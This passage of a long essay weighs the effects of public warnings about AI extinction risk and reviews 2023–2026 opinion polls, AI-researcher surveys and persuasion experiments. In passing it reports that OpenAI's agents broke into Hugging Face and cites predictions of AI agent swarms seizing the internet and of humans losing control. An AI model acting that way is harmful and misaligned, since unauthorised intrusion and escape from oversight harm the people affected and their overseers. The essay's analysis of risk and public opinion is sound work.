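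Those warnings also created most of the field of AI safety, which has to be weighed against the harm they did. Suppose the risk starts at 20%, safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and superintelligence is ten years away. The risk at launch will be about 7%. If warnings only bring the launch forward by two years, it will be 8.6%. But if they also attract enough researchers to remove more than 12.3% of the remaining risk each year, the risk at launch will be lower than it would have been without them. These figures are invented, but they show that proving the warnings sped up AI development doesn't prove they did harm on balance.

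The audience has also changed since 2015. Unlike Altman and Musk, most readers of Coxon's post could not start a laboratory. Companies were already investing enormous sums in AI when the post appeared, so they could hardly have learned from another warning that AI might be powerful.

Nature's version of the charge was about competition between countries, which the September warnings at least did not ease. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. These reactions show that each government can interpret a call for caution as a move in the race, but not that doomsday talk started it, since both were already competing.

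### Warnings as a business strategy

The fiercest accusations followed *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for a slowdown. Amodei wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, laboratories in democratic countries to coordinate their pace, and governments eventually to reach some agreement that included China. Anthropic would admit evaluators without waiting for other companies, and within a day OpenAI promised to do the same.

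David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, answered on 13 September in a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He told Amodei and Altman to slow down if they wanted to, saying that their two companies were the frontier and needed nobody's permission. He accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law so that they could "form a cartel", and of wanting METR, which he considers intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff, to police their competitors. He wrote that if the two companies made new rules a condition of slowing down, it would show that they were after regulatory capture.

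Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years without approving a new major carrier. Compulsory audits could have a similar effect on AI because they cost about the same for companies of any size. If an audit costs $50 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.5% of its revenue on it, while a company with $100 million spends 50%.

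Self-interest and sincerity can go together. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) cites the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell more when the shops were shut. In Il Foglio's view, Amodei is both Baptist and bootlegger, because the limits he accepts for Anthropic become an advantage once the state imposes them on everyone else.

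But Anthropic's profits have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, just as the bootleggers' profits had none on whether drinking was harmful. Anthropic's profits are a reason to want evidence that doesn't depend on Amodei's word. Il Foglio has a stronger objection. Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might take over the internet within six to twelve months and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. He based this on the attack on Hugging Face but, according to Il Foglio, never explained how he got from that attack to his prediction.

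The charge of regulatory capture is partly convincing. Townhall worries about an approval process based on model size, but a size threshold would normally exempt startups. Townhall considers Meta the most exposed competitor, but Meta, by its own figures, made over $60 billion in profit last year, while Anthropic lost between $10 billion and $15 billion from 2021 through 2025, so Meta could afford the audits more easily. Meta would have more to fear from a rule against releasing models that anyone can download and alter, because no company can recall such a model.

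Sacks and Townhall also contradict each other. Sacks told the two companies to agree not to build superintelligence and to stop pretending that antitrust law was an obstacle. Townhall says Amodei wants the government to mediate because competitors who discussed how fast to move would otherwise face antitrust problems. If Townhall is right, Amodei had a legitimate reason to ask for the government's help. Either company could still slow down alone, as Sacks says, but it would give up its lead in the hope that the other followed.

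How the companies respond to actual legislation is better evidence of their motives. OpenAI lobbied to weaken New York's law on reporting incidents, which suggests it doesn't want strict rules to burden its rivals. In the autumn of 2026 someone leaked a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted for a few congressional offices. It would have let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a dangerous model, but it would also have overridden some state laws on AI safety. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, TheZvi argued that the federal standard was far too weak to justify overriding state laws. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, answered that the company wanted to override state law only narrowly and would revise the wording. The draft gives some support to the suspicion that Anthropic wants rules that suit it, but TheZvi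 objected that the rules would have been too lenient, which is the opposite of what Sacks and Townhall fear.

Sacks's doubts about METR are reasonable, since some of the people who fund AI safety groups also invested in Anthropic. But a month later METR publicly called Anthropic's case against misalignment far from adequate, and an evaluator under Anthropic's influence would probably have been less critical.

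Companies may also have a commercial reason to slow down. Sacks pointed out that they face huge liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, and that customers want models that behave predictably. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suggested that an expensive race to build the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch. If so, companies would profit from the slowdown that people who fear extinction want, but that isn't a reason to oppose it.

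Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, draws a more useful conclusion from Amodei's conflict of interest. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and he wants regulation. But he doesn't think Amodei should set the pace, because Anthropic is winning the competition and preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Political lock-in

Early warnings might also commit governments to the wrong priorities. Bareis and colleagues write that the narrative of catastrophic AI is already "creating political lock-in effects", meaning that early decisions make it hard to change course. They note that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the 2023 extinction statement in a speech to the European Parliament, and that Yoshua Bengio later chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice. In the United States, they cite California's bill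 SB 1047, which would have required safety tests for the largest models, and the influence of Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen on the Trump administration.

These examples show influence but not lock-in, since governments that were locked in could not have changed direction as easily as these did. The governor of California vetoed SB 1047. Andreessen is one of the best-known opponents of AI regulation based on fear of extinction, and Vice President JD Vance, whom Bareis and colleagues also mention, told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office. Brookings also describes policymakers moving away from existential risk in 2025, two years after taking it up.

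The EU's duties for general-purpose models are a better candidate for lock-in, because permanent staff now work on them and companies have arranged their own work around them. But they would only be lock-in if the EU kept them after learning that they were useless, and it's too early to know.

*AI going rogue?* raises lock-in in its introduction but does not set out to test it. The paper reviews 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, found by searching two databases in September 2024. Almost none of them discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment, electricity and politics, and many assumed that AI would keep improving by itself. Bareis and colleagues think policymakers should look less at the worst imaginable outcome and more at those conditions. Their criticism of these papers is fair, although the two databases leave out much of the field's work, which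 appears at conferences and online. It is also compatible with taking extinction seriously, since anyone who wanted to slow AI down would have to start with chips and electricity.

### Distress, fatalism and backlash

Telling people that they and their children may all die will upset some of them. There is little research on how AI warnings affect mental health, so the closest evidence comes from climate change. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues published a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. More than half agreed that "humanity is doomed", and over 45% said their feelings about the climate affected their daily lives. The survey can't separate the effect of warnings from the effects of heatwaves, floods, or anger at governments, which many respondents felt had betrayed them. But it does suggest that hearing a frightening idea about the future for years can distress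 many people.

Research on frightening messages suggests that fear usually doesn't stop people from acting. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers, mostly about health, and found that such messages generally changed attitudes and behaviour in the intended direction. The messages worked better when they included something people could do. Someone who reads about superintelligence has no next step as obvious as quitting is for a smoker who reads that smoking causes cancer.

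CFG's *From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper on how to mobilise the public, reports that campaigns centred on extinction haven't produced lasting public involvement. It gives three psychological reasons: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect extinction with their own lives. If that is right, indifference may be a more common reaction than panic.

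Fatalists think people can't remove any of the risk of catastrophe, which makes r zero in the p × r × L rule, so no measure is worth taking. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is 90% likely need not be a fatalist, and should still work hard to prevent it if people can remove much of the risk. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he objected to people who picture AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He wrote that the size of the risk depends on what developers and societies choose to do.

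The belief that nobody can stop AI from being built is the kind of fatalism that has had the clearest consequences so far. Altman gave it as a reason for starting OpenAI, and Amodei relied on much the same idea as late as January 2026, when he called a substantial slowdown untenable. A warning can encourage this belief if it describes superintelligence as deadly and inevitable.

Amodei also blamed alarmists for a political backlash. He thought that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people had become the most prominent, using language that sounded like religion or science fiction and demanding extreme action that the evidence didn't justify. TheZvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, called this account false and unhelpful, and accused Amodei of using "doomerism" as a slur against anyone more worried than he was. There is little evidence for Amodei's explanation. Ó hÉigeartaigh,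 who watched governments lose interest at the Paris summit, attributed their loss of interest to the change of government in the United States. After Coxon gave the bluntest warning yet, senators of both parties showed interest and Amodei himself called for slowing down, though a backlash could still come.

### What people don't say

Keeping quiet about a danger can also do harm. Before the AI debate became heated, Price argued in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* that scientists avoid investigating some possible risks for fear of looking foolish. His main example is cold fusion. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Other laboratories couldn't reproduce the result, and the subject soon became a joke. Price argued that any scientist who took it seriously after that risked ridicule, so hardly anyone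 studied it, and the few who did struggled to get a hearing. He thinks catastrophic risks from new technology are prone to the same treatment. They are unfamiliar and there is little data about them, so people who raise them have to speculate, and may be dismissed by colleagues as both cranks and doomsayers.

Cold fusion is an awkward example because the people who mocked it were probably right. Google later paid about 30 researchers to look again, and in 2019 they reported finding no sign of it. Ridicule saves scientists from wasting years on bad ideas. But Google's project cost only about $10 million, which is little for a fair test of something that could have transformed the world's energy supply. The argument from inductive risk implies that warnings of possible extinction deserve a hearing even if most of them turn out to be wrong.

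Concern about reputation also makes experts' silence hard to interpret. Suppose 40 of 100 experts are privately worried, but only ten will say so. The public may assume that the other 90 see no danger. If the subject then becomes respectable and all 40 speak, the evidence will seem four times stronger, even though the experts are just less embarrassed to speak. The Center for AI Safety hoped that its statement would reveal this kind of hidden agreement. Some of the growth in concern since 2023 may have happened this way, although AI has also become much more capable.

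AI companies' employees may risk money as well as embarrassment by speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* treats these agreements as evidence against the charge that companies use fear of extinction as a distraction, because they restricted talk about every kind of harm. A company that wanted such a distraction would have had no reason to silence people who were spreading that fear. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public without retaliation.

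In September 2026 Coxon and some of his former colleagues said openly that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone. Khanna assumed that everyone at these companies had a private p(doom), and he challenged Amodei to reveal his. Amodei had already done so a year earlier, telling an Axios event there was a 25% chance of things going very badly. The heads of the leading companies had also signed the 2023 statement, so they weren't hiding the belief. If there is a gap between their private beliefs and public conduct, it is more likely to be in how often they mention the risk and how much it affects their decisions. Marks's remark that senior staff at Anthropic were more worried than junior ones suggests that such a gap exists, but he was describing only one company.

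Social pressure can also exaggerate concern. Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on an OpenAI advisory council, who considers the scenarios science fiction and thinks they tempt AI companies because they help recruit a certain type of person. In a company full of such people, an employee with a low p(doom) might keep quiet. Posts on X come only from people who choose to speak, so they can't show which pressure is stronger. A confidential survey of staff at several companies would be much better evidence.

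## What experts and the public say when asked

Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 set off a series of opinion polls. By the end of the month, pollsters had reported that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity and 73% were concerned about human survival. About three months earlier, only 27% of voters had called extinction by AI likely, and 6% had ranked AI among their two most important issues. The warnings may have changed some minds, but much of the difference comes from the pollsters asking different questions.

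### Risk, concern and likelihood

Politico commissioned the first of these polls from Public First, a London research firm. It questioned 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% a moderate one. The 63% in the headlines is the sum of all three, and would be 37% without the moderate answers.

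"Moderate" is in the middle of the scale, which people who haven't thought much about a question tend to choose. It also has no fixed meaning, so nobody can convert the 63% into a probability. One person might call Hubinger's 10% moderate and another significant, while someone who puts the risk at 1% could reasonably call that moderate too, given what is at stake.

Some of the 17% may not have meant what they said. In 2022, the Pew Research Center tested people who volunteer for online surveys, and 12% of those under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

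Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the highest figure, with 38% of Americans very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The sample was 1,202 people, according to Cumhuriyet's *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*. The words "could", "potentially" and "threaten" each make the claim easier to accept. Someone who thinks AI almost certainly won't kill everyone can still be concerned that it might.

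Other polls have asked how likely the risk is or how much priority it deserves. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll by the magazine The Argument, and *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes one that YouGov ran for Yahoo News. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute that used the wording of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. The table also includes a question that YouGov (2023) asked a very large sample before that statement appeared. The table shortens the questions but keeps their main terms.

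| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 1,202 adults | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat |
| AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | 1,001 voters | Should reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority? | 70% agree |
| Politico, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | 63% at least moderate |
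| Yahoo News, October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 adults | How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | 46% very or somewhat |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | How likely is humanity to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Which two issues matter most? | 6% include AI |

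The two questions about likelihood got very different answers, 53% and then 27% about eight months later. Americans did not become calmer about AI in those months, so differences between the polls probably explain the fall. "Destroy humanity" can mean wrecking civilisation, whereas "go extinct" can't. The samples also differed, as The Argument polled registered voters and Yahoo News polled all adults.

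People don't seem to use "likely" in its ordinary sense either. When YouGov asked in 2023 about nine possible causes of human extinction, 44% of Americans considered AI a likely cause and 70% said the same of nuclear weapons, so at least 14% called both likely. But two separate causes can't each have a better than even chance of ending humanity, since it can end only once. Some people may have imagined an AI system launching nuclear weapons, but many probably meant only that they could imagine either one causing extinction.

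The wording of questions about concern can affect the answers. YouGov asked how concerned people were, "if at all", that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". A commenter in *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought this wording probably biased the results. The question does suggest concern, and it offers no other reaction. When YouGov (2026) let 1,099 Americans choose any number of feelings about advances in AI from a list, 47% chose "concerned" and 54% "cautious". In another survey, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and 41% were concerned. This share is lower than the one for AI, though logically it should be at least as high, since AI is a technology. The polls date from different times, which may explain some of the difference, but naming a particular danger probably also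 makes it easier to imagine.

### The same question over time

Pollsters can detect a change in opinion only if they repeat a question, and few have done so for long. Our World in Data points out that most surveys about AI measure opinion at a single point in time. YouGov's 46% in 2023 and Quinnipiac's 73% in 2026 are not evidence of a huge rise in fear, because the two questions are too different to compare.

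YouGov (2023) repeated its question about the end of the human race in November 2023, with 1,989 adults. By then the Center for AI Safety had published its statement and governments had met at Bletchley Park. The share who were very or somewhat concerned fell from 46% to 43%, and the share who were not at all concerned rose from 17% to 23%, so a year of prominent warnings had apparently not made more Americans worried. Britain may have been different, since YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) found a sudden rise, after six years of tracking, in the share of people naming AI as a top threat to human survival.

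American liberals have become more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. Politico's poll found a smaller partisan gap, with 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saying there was at least a moderate risk. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) adds that 17% of each group thought destruction almost certain.

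Gallup (2026) has asked a broader question, whether AI does more harm than good. The share of Americans who think it does was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The increase after 2025 returned opinion to about its 2023 level, so it isn't evidence of a longer-term rise in hostility. The results also depend heavily on whether there is a middle option. Gallup lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did. Quinnipiac, which asked about people's day-to-day lives, reported only harm or good, and 53% chose harm.

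### Slower, paused or stopped

The pollsters also asked what should happen to AI development. Public First's poll for Politico asked people to choose between pausing development to reduce the risks, because AI was already "good enough", and continuing it because of the large benefits. The pause got 48%, continuing got 31%, and 22% didn't know. Quinnipiac gave people four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Another 47% wanted them to slow down. Politico's poll didn't offer that option, so respondents who favoured slowing down may have chosen the pause as the closest answer.

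CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll of 2,051 adults taken on 16–18 September, supports that reading. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they wanted to slow development, not stop it. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked 2,140 adults only about the pace of AI development. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that 64% thought it too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. Roughly three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast".

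The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults in which 55% thought a slowdown would be good, 13% thought it would be bad, and nearly a third weren't sure or didn't answer. When respondents had to choose between developing AI safely and staying ahead of other countries, 73% chose safety and 23% chose staying ahead. This question overstates support for caution, because few people will say they are against safety, and neither option suited people who think a Chinese lead would be the greatest danger.

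The size of the majority therefore depends on the wording, but in every poll here, more people wanted AI to slow down than wanted it to continue at the same pace or go faster. The closest result was among Trump voters in Politico's poll, where 44% chose the pause and 40% chose to continue.

According to *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results, Public First asked the same questions of more than 2,000 people each in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Depending on the country, 55% to 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 22% to 33% thought the risk very low or nonexistent. On average, 12% considered destruction almost certain, compared with 17% in the United States. Loupia (2026) reports in *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité* that 62.3% of French respondents saw at least a moderate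 risk, close to the American figure, and that Germans and Spaniards were clearly less worried.

Public First found that support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. A second British poll, by Opinium, separated pausing development from stopping it, which Public First had combined. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports that 37% wanted to pause the most powerful systems until stronger safeguards were in place, and 18% wanted to stop developing them altogether. Together these groups make up 55%, close to Public First's 51%, but two-thirds of them would let development resume once it was safer.

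### What people worry about unprompted

A survey respondent can agree in a few seconds that AI might end humanity. Such agreement is different from what political scientists call salience, which is how much an issue matters to people when they aren't being asked about it, especially when they vote.

Jain reports that in The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, and 25% of all voters thought so but didn't rank AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who expected extinction and ranked AI that high. They were roughly one in 14 of the people who expected extinction, compared with about one in 18 among everyone else. The figures are rounded, so the true gap could be somewhat larger or smaller, but expecting extinction made very little difference to how important people considered AI.

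Jain thinks the danger remains theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives. He compares it with abortion. Before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade in 2022, polls showed that doing so would be unpopular but gave little idea of how badly it would hurt Republicans. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs fears that only a crisis would make voters care about AI in the same way. Their poll ended in early June, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Coxon resigned, so AI may have become more important to voters since.

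When people choose the subject, they also raise other worries about AI. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports that 57% of the 5,023 American adults surveyed in June 2025 rated the risks of AI to society as high. Pew asked this group to explain why in their own words. According to its *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025), 27% said AI was eroding human skills and relationships, for instance by making people lazy, 18% mentioned false information, and 17% mentioned people's ability to control AI. That last group amounts to about one in ten American adults and includes people who meant that governments regulate too slowly. When the Associated Press asked directly in September 2026, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

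Even people who fear an AI catastrophe may not be thinking of misalignment. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents doing it themselves.

The SmarterArticles essay concludes that the fear is real but does not lead people to act. Its best evidence is that only about 300 people attended a London march in February 2026 that the organisers called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. The essay also points out that AI was not among the 16 national worries in a Gallup poll that March, but this is weaker evidence because Gallup chose the categories, so nobody could have picked AI. In Opinium's poll, however, almost a quarter of British adults said the warnings had led them to use AI less or give it up. People are often wrong about why they changed a habit, so this is only a sign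 of a reaction.

Salience matters to the dispute because it affects what politicians will do. A senator who knows that 63% of voters see a risk, but that hardly any will vote on it, would lose few votes by waiting. The commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum saw climate change as a precedent, since many young people believed humanity was doomed but support for European green parties had not surged.

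### What AI researchers estimate

The best-known survey of experts dates from autumn 2023, when Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. In one question, they asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This wording covers existential risk, which includes more than extinction. According to Kestin and Soares, 1,321 researchers answered the question, and their answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

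The median is the middle answer when all the answers are in order, and the mean is their total divided by the number of people. To see how they can differ so much, suppose ten researchers answer 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16.3%, almost the same as in the survey. The two highest answers make up nearly three-quarters of the total. If both had been 10%, the mean would fall to 6.3% and the median would still be 5%.

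People therefore quote the median to play down the risk and the mean to emphasise it. The median describes a typical researcher better, but it ignores how worried the worried half are, which the p × r × L rule depends on. If each researcher is equally likely to be right, the mean is the probability to use. If the highest answers are mostly careless or theatrical, the median is safer. The choice can decide a policy. For example, under the assumptions least favourable to a long halt to AI development, the halt was worthwhile only if the risk was above 1 in 8, or 12.5%, which lies between the median and the mean.

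Grace and colleagues also varied the wording. They asked some researchers to estimate the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 19.4%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more probable than all the ways together. The researchers made much the same mistake as members of the public who worry more about AI than about technology in general. A third group got the original question, which didn't mention control, with a limit of 100 years, and their median was again 5%.

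Only about 15% of the people invited in 2023 took part, so the results may suffer from response bias, where those who answer differ from those who don't. Suppose half of all AI researchers are worried, and that 20% of the worried reply but only 10% of the others. The overall response rate would still be 15%, but two-thirds of the replies would come from worried people. The bias could also run the other way. Kestin and Soares suggest that people who choose a career in AI may be inclined to underestimate its dangers. Self-selection can have a large effect. The audience at a Harvard talk on the subject gave a median of about 50% to nearly the same question before the speaker began.

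### Newer surveys of researchers

Few respondents to the 2023 survey can have been thinking of systems like today's. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a newer but much smaller survey. The technology site Cybernews questioned 103 people online between 1 and 9 October 2026, all of whom had written or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning.

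If AI that can improve itself existed, 30.4% of respondents thought it very plausible that it would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% thought it somewhat plausible, and only 7.8% thought it not plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, compared with 29.1% who expected it to be bad. The same person can expect a good outcome and still think a disaster plausible. Asked for the greatest risk of the next ten years, 37.9% chose people misusing AI, 28.2% chose structural effects such as the concentration of power, and 20.4% chose misalignment. On the pace of frontier development, 39.2% wanted it slower, 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, and 25.5% wanted no change.

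These percentages are less precise than they look. The 20.4% who chose misalignment were 21 people. Even a random sample of 103 has a margin of error of almost 10 percentage points, and people who agree to an online survey are rarely a random sample. Nearly 44% of the respondents worked in Europe and only 21% in North America, where most of the leading companies are. About a quarter of the respondents thought that AI capable of improving itself already existed, while 35% thought it was between three and 25 years away.

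Another recent survey found that only 3% of AI scientists named extinction as their top worry. This is consistent with the 2023 result, because a researcher who gave the median answer of 5% could easily be among the other 97%. Disinformation and job losses are already happening, and most people worry more about a harm they can see than about one that probably won't occur. Under the p × r × L rule, a 5% chance of losing 8 billion lives is an expected loss of 400 million, which would put extinction far ahead of most other worries, but people don't usually rank their worries by multiplying, and the respondents weren't asked to. The 3% is good evidence that extinction isn't what preoccupies most AI scientists, but we can infer little from it about how probable they think extinction is.

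### What opinion can add to the case for acting

Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* warns against treating majority opinion on this subject as a good guide to the truth. The public has hardly any information of its own about superintelligence. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, so many answers must partly repeat what Amodei and others had just said. Someone who has already taken Hubinger's estimate into account learns almost nothing more about the danger from the opinions of the millions of people who heard it.

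Researchers' answers are somewhat better evidence, because they know how the systems work. But building AI is a different skill from forecasting its effect on humanity, and the inconsistent answers about control suggest that many of the 2023 estimates were rough guesses. Experts don't necessarily converge after examining each other's reasons, as the adversarial collaboration between sceptics and concerned forecasters showed. The survey does show that concern wasn't confined to a fringe. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. A government that decides they are wrong still can't claim that the profession considers the danger negligible.

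Polls are most useful for showing what people would accept. Narayanan and Kapoor object to restricting freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject, and Häggström wants majority consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Quinnipiac found that 86% of respondents favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were against. Support is far lower for stopping development, which also requires the highest probability of catastrophe to justify.

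The same people have little faith in the companies. About half of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders sincerely believed their own warnings, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing, but 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in those leaders. That distrust is a reason to have someone outside the companies run the tests, but it doesn't show whether people would consent to superintelligence. To find that out, a pollster would have to ask what chance of extinction they would accept in return for cures and greater wealth, rather than how concerned they are.

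## What happens when people hear and discuss the arguments

Most people polled about AI and extinction have never heard the case for the danger at length. Some researchers have therefore given people an article, a talk or several days of discussion and measured what changed. Their results help show whether the arguments persuade people, improve their understanding of the subject, and lead them to act. These effects are separate, since people can change their minds without learning much, and even those who do learn more may not contact a politician.

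### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 about 180 people went to a Harvard book talk by Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spent 13 minutes arguing that sufficiently advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches in Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. For example, Kestin asked whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI, because they learn from human writing and so may interpret human aims better. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

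Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and could match both sets of answers for 89 people. They adapted the question about extinction or severe disempowerment from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, but told people to assume that companies developed AI largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. If each range is counted as its midpoint, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but it can only move from one midpoint to another, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer.

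| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers moved most, perhaps because more of what they heard was new to them. Estimates before the talk were similar at every level of familiarity, so the newcomers hadn't started out less worried. The experts' result comes from two people, and if two people change their minds at random, both will move down one time in four. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better placed to engage with the objections.

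The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, so it doesn't represent the public. The study had no control group. Some people may have given a higher number the second time because they felt they were supposed to, although the survey was anonymous. Soares, the speaker, co-wrote both the book and the study. The study's other author moderated the talk, so neither was a neutral judge of the event. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and those who found the talk unconvincing may have been less willing to fill in the second. If none of the 40 had changed their minds, the average rise would have been 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

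The study is fair evidence that an hour with a persuasive speaker makes an already worried audience somewhat more worried. It can't show how much of the change came from the arguments.

### Tests with something to compare

People often change their answers even when nobody has persuaded them. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, about 500 Americans estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one short argument, and estimated it again. Afterwards 20% gave a higher number, 15% gave a lower one, and the average rose by only about 1.3%. The arguments were all supposed to be reasons for worry, so many of the people whose answers changed were probably failing to repeat their first answer. Answers changed more in both directions when people used a slider, which makes it hard to give the same number twice. At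 Harvard, 33% gave higher answers after the talk and only 7% gave lower ones, which suggests that the talk had a real effect on its audience.

In an earlier round with 40 people, AI Impacts had listed counterarguments under each argument. Three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them, often after calling the argument fairly compelling. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. Whether people become more or less worried may therefore depend on which side they hear last, and at Harvard, Soares could reply to Kestin's objections.

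The argument from expert opinion did worst, though campaigners use it very often. Participants had just put the probability of extinction at 24% on average, and the argument included the experts' estimate of about 5%. A commenter plausibly suggested that some participants may have moved their own estimates towards the experts'.

Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes a larger experiment, a master's project at Oxford that randomly divided 1,200 Americans into three groups of readers and a control group. Each group of readers got a different article about how AI could cause a catastrophe. One article was frightening, another was hopeful about ways to reduce the risk, and the third began with fear and ended with hope. The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk most. After reading it, 9% called the existential risk extremely high, compared with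 2% of the control group.

All three articles increased support for regulating AI through a federal agency. The hopeful one scored highest, though the differences between the three weren't significant. Its readers found it more credible and were more likely to think regulation would work. This fits the research on health warnings, in which frightening messages work better when they include something people can do. The frightening article raised support for a six-month pause the most. But there was only one article of each kind, so something other than tone may explain the results. Johanna also warns that the project tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

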